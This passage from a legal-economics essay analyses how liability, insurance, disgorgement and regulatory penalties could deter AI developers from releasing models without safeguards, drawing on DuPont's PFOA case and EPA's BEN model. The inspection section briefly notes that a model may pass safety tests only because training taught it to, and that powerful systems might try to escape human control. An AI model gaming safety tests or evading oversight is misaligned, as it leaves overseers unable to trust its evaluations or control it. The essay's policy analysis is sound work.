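These judgments relied on valuations from early 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. A liability of $20 billion would be a little over 1% of that value, and even $1 trillion would be about 57%.

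### How far share value deters

A developer's owners can lose more than victims could collect, because a catastrophe could make their shares worthless even if none of that value reached the victims. In the hypothetical release, a 1% chance of losing the company's full value of $1.75 trillion is an expected loss of $17.5 billion, nearly nine times the gain from leaving out the safeguard. At that probability, a loss of just over $200 billion, or about 11% of the company's value, would give the owners enough reason to include the safeguard. Shavell's asset cap may therefore be a much smaller problem for a company of this size than for a developer worth $50 billion.

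This conclusion depends on several doubtful assumptions. A share's price reflects the future profits investors expect, which a court can't seize today. A company can sell new shares to pay a judgment, but investors will buy them only if they think its business will be worth more than it owes. If Anthropic owed $1 trillion and investors thought its business would be worth $500 billion after the catastrophe, they wouldn't buy, because their money would go to the victims. The victims might receive the reorganized company in a bankruptcy and collect some of its later profits, but whether it could still make any would depend on governments and customers. Share prices can also fall quickly, so a company that could pay one month might be unable to pay the next.

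The people who decide when to release a model may also have different incentives from the shareholders. An executive with stock options gains when the share price rises above a set level, but loses nothing more if it falls further below that level. In Akey and Appel's study, the increase in pollution came mainly from companies whose executives' pay rose most with the volatility of the share price. An investor with shares in thousands of companies has more reason to be cautious, because a catastrophe would also damage their other holdings, but they may have little say over the release date.

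A high valuation can even encourage haste. If investors pay $1.75 trillion for a company because they expect it to dominate a market, falling behind could cost it hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose winning the market were worth an extra $1 trillion to the developer, and leaving out the safeguard raised its chance of winning by 2 percentage points. The expected gain would then be $20 billion instead of $2 billion, more than the owners' expected loss of $17.5 billion from the catastrophe.

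Trout gives more weight to this race than to the asset cap. Startups must grow quickly to keep their investors, so falling behind can seem a much more pressing danger than a rare disaster. Some of their leaders also believe that whoever builds highly capable AI first will shape the future of humanity. Trout doubts that Musk or Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would behave much differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. Trout is guessing at two people's motives, but Shavell's model does have a gap, because it leaves out future profits and everything people want besides money.

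Smaller developers are closer to the injurers in the model. The French company Mistral was worth about $6 billion in early 2025, so a shortcut with a 1% chance of losing everything would have cost its owners $60 million on average. The shortcut would have been worth taking for them if it earned more than that. For a research group with $1 million, the threshold would be $10,000.

A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't withdraw the copies if a danger appears, and it may earn nothing from them to pay for the harm. A large company that publishes weights still has as much to lose as one that keeps them secret. But a small group that adapts those weights and removes a safeguard may have almost nothing to lose, and it may be impossible to identify.

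### Compulsory insurance

If injurers won't buy enough insurance, the law can require them to. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person expects to lose $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of coverage, the premium is $5,000, so the person has to weigh much more of the danger when deciding whether to go ahead.

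Insurance also makes people more careful if the insurer can see how careful they are. An uninsured person who cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point reduces their expected loss by only $100, but the same precaution would reduce an insured person's premium by $500.

If the insurer can't observe care, compulsory insurance can make matters worse. The premium is then the same for everyone, and paying it leaves the injurer with less to lose. In another of Shavell's examples, someone with $200,000 faces a possible liability of $1 million and pays $30,000 for $500,000 of coverage. An accident would still bankrupt them, but they would now lose only their remaining $170,000. An AI insurer could easily check whether a developer had installed a particular filter, but would find it much harder to judge how thoroughly the developer had searched for dangerous abilities, or whether managers would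 act on a warning.

The amount of coverage is a larger obstacle. Suppose the law made the developer with $50 billion buy another $20 billion of coverage, and the insurer could see whether the model had the safeguard. Leaving out the safeguard would raise the fair premium by $200 million. With the added risk to its own assets, the developer's expected loss would be $0.7 billion, still well below its $2 billion gain. The insurer would have no reason to insist on the safeguard as long as the developer paid the higher premium.

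Deterring the omission would require the developer to carry about $150 billion of coverage. By Trout's figures, the capital backing all American property and liability insurance is only about $1.1 trillion, and it must also cover hurricanes, fires and car accidents. Existing policies also tend to exclude war-like acts and critical infrastructure failures, which are among the more plausible forms of AI catastrophe.

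Trout argues for a narrower requirement that would cover only catastrophes and lead developers to form a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders would own. Developers could not meet the requirement through insurers they owned individually. A shared insurer could pay for safety research that no company wants to fund alone because its competitors would benefit too. It could also set common minimum standards, which would make it less costly for any one developer to be careful. These benefits are a better argument for insurance than the extra $20 billion of coverage. But a mutual would belong to the companies it was supposed to restrain, and they might all prefer low premiums to strict inspections.

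Shavell also considers the opposite policy of banning liability insurance, which could make people who dislike risk more careful. The Soviet Union banned it, apparently for that reason. A ban would have little effect on a developer that did not want insurance anyway.

### Minimum assets and the nuclear model

The law could instead bar companies from releasing powerful models unless they hold a minimum amount of assets. Unlike insurance, this does not weaken the incentive to take care. But it shuts out some companies whose activity would do more good than harm, which is why Shavell finds that the best minimum is always lower than the potential harm.

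In one of his examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100, whatever care people take, so only people who value it at more than 10 should go ahead. Some value it at 15 and others at 5. Requiring at least 50 in assets stops everyone who values it at 5, because anyone with that much expects to lose at least 5. But it also stops people who value it at 15 and have less than 50. Requiring 100 in assets or insurance works better here, because anyone with 10 can pay the premium, and only those who value the activity at 15 will want to.

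Similarly, the developer in the hypothetical release could not pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe but could pay the $10 billion of expected harm. A minimum of $200 billion would stop it from releasing even the safe version of its model, which might be very useful. Such a minimum would also leave the market to a few giant companies. That may have been an improvement in the Texas oil fields, where larger drillers had better safety records, but AI developers have no comparable record.

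Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of an American nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of every large reactor in the country contribute to a shared fund, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The insurance and the fund total roughly $16 billion, and the act limits the industry's liability to that amount.

This system gives victims a fairly reliable source of money, but it is a weak deterrent. If the law limited the AI developer's liability to $16 billion, a 1% chance of catastrophe would cost it $160 million on average, less than a third of what it expects to lose under ordinary liability. The limit would therefore make carelessness more profitable. Nuclear operators have another reason to be careful, because they have to satisfy a safety regulator before they can run a reactor.

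Trout's earlier proposal of a fee on training runs could make up for the limit on what a developer can pay, because the government would charge in advance for the risk of harm beyond that limit. A fee of about $10 billion for leaving out the safeguard would deter the developer from doing so, and the developer could afford it. But the government would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe and know whether the developer would use the safeguard.

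### Making other companies pay the remainder

Another way around the asset cap is to hold someone else liable for what the injurer can't pay. Shavell discusses this for parent companies and lenders, and it amounts to reversing the *Bestfoods* decision. It improves care if the other party has money at stake and can observe or control what the injurer does. A large company that owned a small AI laboratory could both observe and control the laboratory's work.

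Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) extends the idea to competitors. If one developer of the most advanced models caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the others would have to cover the rest. If the developer in the hypothetical release had five such competitors, all large enough to pay, each of them would owe $190 billion after the developer paid its $50 billion.

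If the developer left out the safeguard, its own expected loss would still be only $0.5 billion. But its five competitors would each expect to lose $1.9 billion, for a total of $9.5 billion. They would have a strong reason to make sure the safeguard was included, perhaps by agreeing on common safety standards, sharing their research or paying for the safeguard.

The competitors would have to act together, however, because none would spend $2 billion alone on the safeguard to avoid an expected loss of $1.9 billion, and each would prefer the others to pay. Competition law might also prevent them from agreeing to delay a release, and few developers would let their rivals inspect an unreleased model. A developer could even demand money from the rest by threatening to be careless.

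The rule would also charge careful companies for dangers they could not reduce. A company could avoid liability by keeping its models just below the level of ability at which the rule applied, which might be useful if weaker models were safer. But the small developers with the least to lose might also stay below that level, and then nobody would have to pay for any harm those developers could not cover.

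## Whether the remedy must wait for the catastrophe

Under ordinary liability, the developer in the hypothetical release pays only after someone suffers harm. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate how this weakens disgorgement with an act that earns a person $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. Compensatory damages would cost the person $250 on average, which would deter the act. Disgorgement would cost only $50 on average, so the person would go ahead.

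The gap widens as the harm becomes less likely. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% and disgorgement comes only after the event, the developer would expect to return $20 million of its $2 billion gain.

Besides increasing the award, the law could change the event that triggers the remedy. It could require payment after a near miss, or for the unsafe release itself, before it has harmed anyone.

### The smallest award that deters

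Let *g* be the developer's gain from leaving out the safeguard, *S* the sum the law orders it to pay, and *y* its assets. Let *q* be the extra chance of having to pay that comes from leaving out the safeguard. A court can collect only the smaller of *S* and *y*, so the developer's expected profit from the omission is:

*g* − *q* × min(*S*, *y*)

The remedy deters the omission only if this profit is negative:

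*q* × min(*S*, *y*) > *g*

Both the award and the developer's assets must therefore be larger than *g*/*q*, the amount Cooter and Porat's formula gives.

Under this condition, a remedy can deter a developer with $50 billion and a $2 billion gain only if the probability of the remedy's trigger, *q*, is above 4%. The catastrophe has a 1% chance, so it is too unlikely to be the only trigger, however the court calculates the award. The owners of a company worth $1.75 trillion might be deterred by a trigger with a probability of about 0.1%, but only if a judgment could cost them the company's entire value.

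### The hypothetical release under three triggers

Suppose a public authority would discover the missing safeguard half the time, a figure as invented as the others. The table takes each remedy on its own and shows what the developer would expect to pay:

| Trigger | Remedy | Award | Expected payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (1%) | Compensation | $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | Omission profitable |
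| Catastrophe (1%) | Disgorgement | $2 billion | $0.02 billion | Omission profitable |
| Catastrophe (1%) | Disgorgement divided by 1% | $200 billion | $0.5 billion | Omission profitable |
| Near miss (10%) | Compensation | $0.1 billion | $0.01 billion | Omission profitable |
| Near miss (10%) | Weil's punitive damages | $100 billion | $5 billion | Omission deterred |
| Near miss (10%) | Disgorgement divided by 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion | Break-even |
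| Unsafe release (50%) | Disgorgement | $2 billion | $1 billion | Omission profitable |
| Unsafe release (50%) | Doubled disgorgement | $4 billion | $2 billion | Break-even |

Even the $0.5 billion that the developer expects to pay for a catastrophe may be too high an estimate. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

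The trigger matters more than the measure because it determines whether any award can deter risky deployment. Once the trigger is likely enough to occur, the measure also matters a great deal. After a near miss, for instance, the expected payment ranges from $10 million to $5 billion depending on the measure.

An award based on the developer's gain is the smallest that can deter. If courts impose the award after a near miss, anything above $20 billion is enough, while Weil's formula gives $100 billion. If courts impose it for the unsafe release itself, anything above $4 billion is enough. A careful developer that a court wrongly found careless could survive paying $4 billion, but not $100 billion.

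Setting the smaller award also requires less knowledge about the catastrophe. Once an authority had decided that the law required the safeguard, it would need to estimate only how much the developer gained by omitting the safeguard and how likely the authority was to discover the omission.

However, Weil's award has a larger margin for error. Collecting the developer's whole $50 billion after a near miss would deter the omission as long as the chance of a near miss was above 4%, while a $20 billion award would fail to deter it at 9%. Neither award would deter the omission if a cheap filter cut the chance to 1%.

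Doubled disgorgement for the release has the same weakness. If the authority assumed that it discovered half of all omissions but discovered only 40%, the developer would expect to pay $1.6 billion and keep $400 million. Adding a margin would address this, as Polinsky and Shavell suggest for errors about the gain. An award of three times the gain, or $6 billion, would deter whenever the chance of discovery was above one third. An award of ten times the gain would deter whenever that chance was above 10%, and the developer could still pay it.

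Ordinary liability could provide some of this margin. A developer that expected to break even after doubled disgorgement would still face compensatory damages if a catastrophe happened. These would cost it about $0.5 billion on average, or about $0.25 billion if the authority required the missing safeguard whenever it discovered an omission. Either amount would make the omission unprofitable, as in Huang's mixture of remedies.

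American law would make some of these awards hard to impose. The $20 billion award after a near miss is 200 times the victims' loss, so a court that treated it as punitive damages would probably reject it. A legislature could instead pass a statute that sets a fine or civil penalty at a multiple of the gain. Federal racketeering law, as quoted by Polinsky and Shavell, already allows a fine of up to twice an offender's gross profits.

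### DuPont's decision in 1984

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) studied DuPont, an American chemical company that could easily pay for the harm it caused but still had a financial reason to cause it. DuPont used a compound called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By the early 1980s its scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1984 the company learned that PFOA had reached the tap water of nearby towns.

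The heads of DuPont's business units met that May to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it with an incinerator to reduce emissions, or keep using it without one. They continued without one and more than doubled production.

Lawsuits later exposed a memo on the meeting that listed the incinerator's cost as $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. From this, Shapira and Zingales calculated a total cost of about $19 million in 1984 terms. They estimated the cost to human health at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the most exposed districts. Building the incinerator was clearly worthwhile for society, and DuPont could easily have paid for it, since the Teflon business that depended on PFOA was worth about $1.1 billion to the company.

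By 2017 the pollution had cost DuPont roughly $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and health monitoring, including $670 million to settle about 3,500 lawsuits. But DuPont paid most of this more than 20 years after the meeting. A company values a distant payment less than an immediate one because it can invest the money in the meantime. At 1984 interest rates, those payments were worth only about $100 million to DuPont when it made the decision.

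The incinerator therefore made financial sense only if DuPont thought it had more than a 19% chance of having to pay. If the same $1.1 billion had been due immediately, that threshold would have been less than 2%. Making DuPont disgorge what it saved by not building the incinerator would have been a weaker deterrent than damages, even with full interest for the delay. DuPont would have returned its $19 million only if a court held it liable, so polluting would have been profitable at any probability of liability below 100%.

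Shapira and Zingales think the executives probably put the chance below 19%, because DuPont's eventual liability depended on four unlikely events. A family connection led the first plaintiffs, farmers whose cattle had died, to a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their records. DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realizing that opponents could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just adopted an unusual rule that let people sue over exposure to a danger. The plaintiffs' lawyers then spent settlement money on a health study, offering residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

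This calculation is less convincing than it looks because any history seems improbable if one multiplies the chances of its particular steps, as Shavell noted of accidents. Another lawyer or leak might also have exposed DuPont. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let chemical companies report risks late without full penalties. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined, so companies had evidently left many risks unreported.

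The documents also do not prove that the executives made this calculation. The memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low exposure to PFOA was not a health hazard, though it left out important findings. The study shows that pollution could have been the profitable choice even for a company that foresaw the eventual bill, but it does not show how often companies make such choices, and Shapira and Zingales do not claim that it does.

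### Delay and silence

Delay would weaken the remedies for an AI release too. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort claim can take several years, and sometimes decades, to go from filing to final judgment. Suppose the hypothetical developer could earn 15% a year on its money and would have to pay five years after the release. An award of $20 billion after a near miss would then be worth about $10 billion at the time of the release, which would cut the developer's expected cost from $2 billion to $1 billion. The court would need to award about $40 billion to bring the developer back to break-even.

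Courts could correct for the delay by adding interest from the date of the wrong, and Shapira and Zingales's proposals include changing the rules on such interest. But interest charged to a company has little effect on managers who have left. By the time the PFOA story became public, the relevant executives from the 1980s had died or retired, or were not mentioned in the press. Lawsuits over AI may not take decades to arrive, but an executive who expects to leave or sell shares within two years may care little about a judgment five years away.

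A remedy available only after harm occurs also gives a company a reason not to look for harm. When DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of PFOA, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." Shapira and Zingales warn that a larger sanction, *S*, could increase this temptation and so lower the chance of discovery, *q*. They would prefer to raise *q* first, for example by letting insiders with evidence of pollution sue on the government's behalf.

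The West Virginia rule that helped the plaintiffs, known as medical monitoring, lets people recover the cost of regular medical tests before they become ill if a company has negligently exposed them to a dangerous substance. Most US states do not recognize the doctrine. Litigation against 3M, which supplied DuPont with PFOA, stalled in Minnesota partly for that reason.

An equivalent rule for AI might let hospitals or power companies recover the cost of protecting themselves against a carelessly released model. That cost might be far below the developer's $2 billion gain, so having to pay it might not deter the developer by itself. But the lawsuit could force the developer to reveal what it knew. In West Virginia, money from the monitoring case paid for the study that linked PFOA to disease, which led to the much larger settlement of 2017.

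### Regulation with a fine

Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish three ways for the law to influence AI developers: rules that require safety practices, penalties for breaking those rules, and damages after harm occurs. A remedy for the unsafe release itself is a penalty for breaking a rule, so someone must decide in advance which safeguards the law requires, and someone must check whether developers use them. A critic could fairly say that this is regulation backed by a fine and has little to do with disgorgement.

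Negligence law needs a standard as well, but a court can wait until after the accident to set it. The court then knows how the system failed and can ask whether a particular test or filter would have prevented the failure. An authority that acts before any accident has no failure to examine and must consider every way the model might cause harm. This is a considerable disadvantage when the technology changes quickly. Van der Merwe and colleagues count the ability to decide case by case as one of tort law's main strengths.

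A remedy for the risky release itself avoids one of tort law's main difficulties. In tort, a victim must show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, but someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. An authority can penalize a missing safeguard without tracing any harm to it.

Although the remedy is a form of regulation, its size still matters. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low to deter the hypothetical developer, so a regulator would need a penalty based on the developer's gain or on another figure of similar size.

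If the authority finds before a release that a safeguard is missing, ordering the developer to add it is better than disgorgement. But inspectors will miss some omissions or find them too late. The prospect of doubled disgorgement gives the developer a reason to include the safeguard even in releases that nobody inspects in time.

The two approaches also support each other. Courts often treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a standard written for the penalty would help victims who sued after an accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues favor keeping both kinds of law, but they would probably prefer regulation if forced to choose.

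Both approaches need reliable information, and a regulator that depends on companies to report their own dangers may not get it. US law required chemical companies to tell the EPA about substantial risks, but they could easily argue that a risk was not yet substantial. DuPont reported PFOA under several names. When tests found more PFOA in the environment than the company's safety guideline allowed, DuPont raised the guideline from 1 part per billion to 150. An AI developer that writes its own safety framework could also loosen a limit just as a model approaches it.

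### What inspectors can find out

Some failures are fairly easy to check for. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that filters meant to stop its models from helping build biological weapons had not covered all of its traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. An inspector with access to the company's systems could probably have found out whether the filters were running. Without one, the public learned of the gap from the company, about four months after it ended.

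The case also shows a limit of disgorgement. If the gap was an oversight, it may have saved Anthropic very little money, in which case disgorgement would take very little back. A fixed penalty or one based on the danger would give a company more reason to check that its filters work.

It is much harder to judge whether a company has done enough to discover dangerous behavior in its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect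 the risk if it were higher.

The reviewers' evidence was limited because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, although it did neither.

METR's access then improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees, and that it could not veto their reports. Anthropic compared these evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR was there because Anthropic had agreed to it.

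With access to extensive unpublished data, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. An outsider who saw only the published report would have had little reason to suspect this.

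A court would need more than this suspicion to take $4 billion from a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could say that there were redactions and whether they affected its conclusions, but readers could not check its reasoning. An authority that imposed penalties would need a legal right to such evidence and a confidential way to present it in court.

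A more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A model may do well on a safety test only because its training taught it to pass such tests. More access would not solve this, because the company's own staff may not know whether the model would try to escape control.

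The hypothetical developer can afford to pay up to 25 times its gain, so in principle even a 5% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. But inspectors must also be able to tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose they find fault with half of unsafe releases and, by mistake, with a tenth of safe ones. Leaving out the safeguard then raises the chance of paying by only 40 percentage points, so the award must exceed $5 billion, compared with $4 billion if inspectors never faulted safe releases. A developer that included the safeguard would still expect to pay about $500 million. If inspectors found fault with safe and unsafe releases equally often, no award could deter developers from leaving out the safeguard.

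This favors penalties for specific failures, such as switching off a required filter or skipping a required test, over penalties for misjudging a model's overall danger. The drawback is that developers may concentrate on what inspectors can check. A developer could run every required filter and test but avoid a less familiar experiment that might give it a reason to delay the release.

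## Measuring what an AI developer gained

To set the $4 billion award for the unsafe release, an authority would have to know that the developer gained $2 billion by leaving out the safeguard. No company's accounts list that sum, so the authority would have to estimate what the developer would have earned with the safeguard and subtract that from what it actually earned.

### Five measures of one gain

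Suppose that the safeguard would have cost $300 million and delayed the launch by four months, during which the model earned $1.7 billion after running costs. Over its whole life, the model brings in $12 billion of revenue and costs $4 billion to run. The developer also spends $10 billion on research into later models, so its accounts show a loss of $2 billion. A court could measure the gain in at least five ways:

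| Measure | Amount | What the court must find out | Who holds the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting profit | None | The company's total income and costs | The company |
| Revenue from the model | $12 billion | How much customers paid for this model | Partly suppliers and staff, once the company has paid them |
| Cost saved by the untaken precaution | $0.3 billion | The price of the safeguard | The company |
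| Value of the earlier release | $1.7 billion | Sales and running costs with a later launch | The company |
| Rise in the company's value | Unknown | What investors would have paid for a company that used the safeguard | Shareholders, including founders and staff |

The $2 billion consists of the saved cost and the gain from releasing earlier. The saved cost is much easier to prove, because an engineer can estimate what a filter or a round of testing would have cost. But a court that took only the saved $300 million would leave the developer with $1.7 billion, and the argument from measurement error shows how much harm a leftover profit like that can justify.

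The same choice arises in ordinary accident cases. In Sher's example of the injured worker, the manufacturer made $1,000 from extra production and saved $500 by not installing a safety device. Sher counts the $1,000 as the gain, whereas Cooter and Porat's measure would count the $500. Their measure is better if the manufacturer could have increased production just as much with the device installed.

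Revenue, by contrast, overstates the gain. An award of $12 billion would be six times the gain, which would deter carelessness but could ruin a careful developer that a court wrongly found careless. Revenue is also hard to measure, partly because one subscription may cover several models. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, notes that companies also count sales through partners differently. Anthropic's total includes what customers spend through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI's leaves out the partner's cut of some such sales.

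### How a company can gain while losing money

Dina reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. If a court had based disgorgement on the company's profit for the quarter, the award would have been zero, however reckless its releases had been. Yet OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

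A decision can benefit a company financially even if the company still reports a loss. The hypothetical developer lost $2 billion, but it would have lost $4 billion if it had paid for the safeguard and launched four months later. Omitting the safeguard was worth as much to its owners as an extra $2 billion of profit. A court should therefore compare the company's actual result with the result it would have had with the safeguard, even if both are losses.

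Overall profit also depends on which costs the accountants include. In the same quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Its "adjusted" operating margin, which leaves out certain costs, was 15%, equivalent to a profit of about $2.5 billion. OpenAI's adjusted loss left out pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion for the quarter according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that cites The Wall Street Journal. Subtracting that pay would make OpenAI's loss larger, although the staff who received the shares gained $2.6 billion.

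Sher suggests that when the profit from a wrong is hard to prove, a court could estimate it from the company's overall profit margin. That might work for an established manufacturer, but OpenAI's adjusted operating margin was −109%, so this method would imply that the company lost $1.09 on every dollar of sales that the wrong brought in.

### Gains that founders, staff and investors hold

The rise in a company's value includes profits that the company has yet to make, so it might be a better measure for a business that is still losing money. However, a court would find it very hard to isolate the effect of one missing safeguard. A $2 billion gain would be only 0.16% of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation. Share prices often move by more than that in a day for no obvious reason, and a company without publicly traded shares may get a new valuation only when it raises money.

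The rise in a company's value can also be far too high a measure of its gain. If investors believe that an early launch will help a company dominate its market, its value might rise by tens of billions of dollars, most of which may never turn into profit. Adding the rise in value to the profit from early sales would count some of the gain twice.

Most of the rise in the company's value belongs to shareholders, who may have sold by the time a court acts. Suppose an engineer sells $5 million of shares soon after the release, and the price falls when the public learns about the missing safeguard. The buyer takes that loss. If the court then takes $2 billion from the company, the buyer bears part of that too, while the engineer keeps the $5 million.

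Whether a court could recover the engineer's money would depend on what the engineer did. A manager who chose to leave out the safeguard is a wrongdoer and might be ordered to give up a personal gain. But the law of restitution generally protects people who gave something of value in good faith. It would usually protect an employee who earned the shares by working, or an outside investor who sold shares, without knowing that the safeguard had been left out.

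Companies or legislators could make gains easier to recover later by delaying when managers may sell their shares and cancelling some of those shares if a court finds a serious omission. US stock exchanges already require listed companies to recover execut​ives' bonuses that were based on misstated accounts. Deterrence depends less on recovering every dollar than on reaching the few people who decide when to release a model. Making the company pay still gives its owners a reason to restrain those people, even if much of the gain has already gone elsewhere.

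### Separating the unsafe choice from everything else

Apportionment means dividing a profit between the wrong and its other causes. US copyright law has a rule for this that could suit AI cases. The copyright owner must prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer must prove which expenses to deduct and how much of the profit came from something other than the copied work.

In the leading case, *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corp.* (1940), the film *Letty Lynton* had copied parts of a play. The trial court awarded the playwrights the film's entire net profit, about $588,000. The appeals court reduced the award to a fifth of that, about $118,000, because much of the film's success came from its stars and the studio's own work. Expert witnesses had put the play's contribution at between 5% and 12%, but the court chose a higher figure so that any mistake would favor the playwrights.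 The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award.

Applied to the hypothetical release, the copyright rule would work like this:

1. The authority proves that the model brought in $12 billion.
2. The developer proves that it cost $4 billion to run, which leaves $8 billion.
3. The developer proves that it would have earned $6.3 billion of that anyway by launching four months later, which leaves $1.7 billion.
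4. The court adds the $300 million that the developer saved on the safeguard.

If the developer had no good evidence for the third step, it could lose the whole $8 billion. The developer is better placed to prove that step because it has the sales records and the forecasts, though the result seems harsh. If the authority had to prove every step instead, the developer would keep whatever the authority could not prove, and awards would tend to be too low. When the aim is to deter careless releases, awards that are too low are more dangerous than awards that are too high. The copyright rule is much less suitable where courts often mistake careful developers for careless ones.

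An AI developer's gain is in one respect easier to measure than the film profits in *Sheldon*. No one could say how many people would have watched *Letty Lynton* without the borrowed plot, but the safe version of a model would have had nearly all the abilities of the released one. The court could therefore concentrate on how long the safeguard would have delayed the launch and whether it would have put customers off.

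Deducting costs is more likely to cause trouble. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court limited disgorgement in securities cases to net profits, as Mondaq explains, so courts have to decide which expenses count. Suppose the model cost $3 billion to train and the developer assigns a quarter of that to the four extra months of sales. The $1.7 billion would shrink to $950 million. A court should reject this deduction, because the developer would have paid to train the model whichever launch date it chose. The court should deduct only the costs that the unsafe choice added, such as the computing power used to serve customers in those four months.

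Keele (2017), writing in the Brigham Young University Law Review, argues that judges put too much emphasis on whether the defendant acted willfully, and attributes part of the confusion to disagreement about what disgorgement is for. If its purpose is to remove the incentive for risky deployment, as it is here, courts should deduct the same costs whether the developer acted from greed or carelessness.

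When the evidence of a defendant's profit is poor, a court may award only part of that profit. Huang describes *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ordered Nebraska to pay for taking river water that belonged to Kansas. The disgorgement award was roughly half the damages for Kansas's loss, so Nebraska paid about one and a half times that loss in total. Its profit was probably several times the loss. A state or company that expected such an award would still have a financial reason to take the water.

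### How the US environmental agency calculates a polluter's gain

The US Environmental Protection Agency has more practice than most courts at valuing precautions that companies did not take. Its policy is that a civil penalty should recover at least what the violator gained by breaking the rules. Since 1984 its staff have used a computer model called BEN, short for "benefit", to estimate that gain for settlement negotiations. If a case goes to trial, an expert in financial economics makes an independent estimate and testifies about it.

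EPA (2005) explains that BEN compares the payments a company would have made if it had complied on time with the payments it actually made. A company that installs equipment late still pays for it, but can invest the money elsewhere in the meantime. A company that avoids running costs, such as labor and energy, usually never pays them.

Suppose a factory should have bought a $1 million filter but bought it three years late, and so avoided $50,000 a year in running costs. Suppose also that it could earn 10% a year on its money. Leaving out tax and inflation, which BEN includes, the calculation has three steps:

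1. Paying $1 million three years late is equivalent to paying about $751,000 on time, so the delay saved $249,000.
2. Three yearly payments of $50,000 were worth about $124,000 at the start, which brings the gain to $373,000.
3. If the factory pays the penalty five years after the violation began, five years of interest at 10% raises the sum to about $601,000.

The interest rate has a large effect on the final figure, which would be only about $348,000 at 5% a year. EPA acknowledges "substantial differences of opinion" about how BEN handles interest and inflation.

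Academic economists finished a review of the model in January 2004, after the US Senate asked for one. EPA expected the changes that followed to have an insignificant effect across its cases as a whole. This is some evidence that the arithmetic is sound, but it cannot show how close the estimates are to what violators gained, because nobody observes what a violator would have earned by complying.

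EPA says that some of BEN's standard assumptions make its estimates low. For instance, the model assumes that the company pays the highest tax rate, which lowers the estimated cost of compliance because that cost is deductible. A penalty equal to a low estimate would leave violations profitable. EPA therefore adds a second sum based on the seriousness of the violation, so that violators end up worse off than companies that complied. This resembles the extra amount that Polinsky and Shavell suggested adding to an estimate of the gain. But BEN's inputs do not include the chance that a violation goes undiscovered, so the second sum also has to make up for violators who never pay.

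The EPA rejected a proposal to charge violators the smaller of their gain and the environmental damage. It objected that a company would then break the law whenever it expected to gain more than the measurable damage. It also considered environmental damage extremely hard to value in money.

BEN is still in use, and EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models* lists a 2024 version that needs little more than the cost of compliance and a few dates. These inputs are enough because BEN assumes that the violation did not change the company's revenue. For example, a power station sells the same electricity with or without a filter, so only its costs differ.

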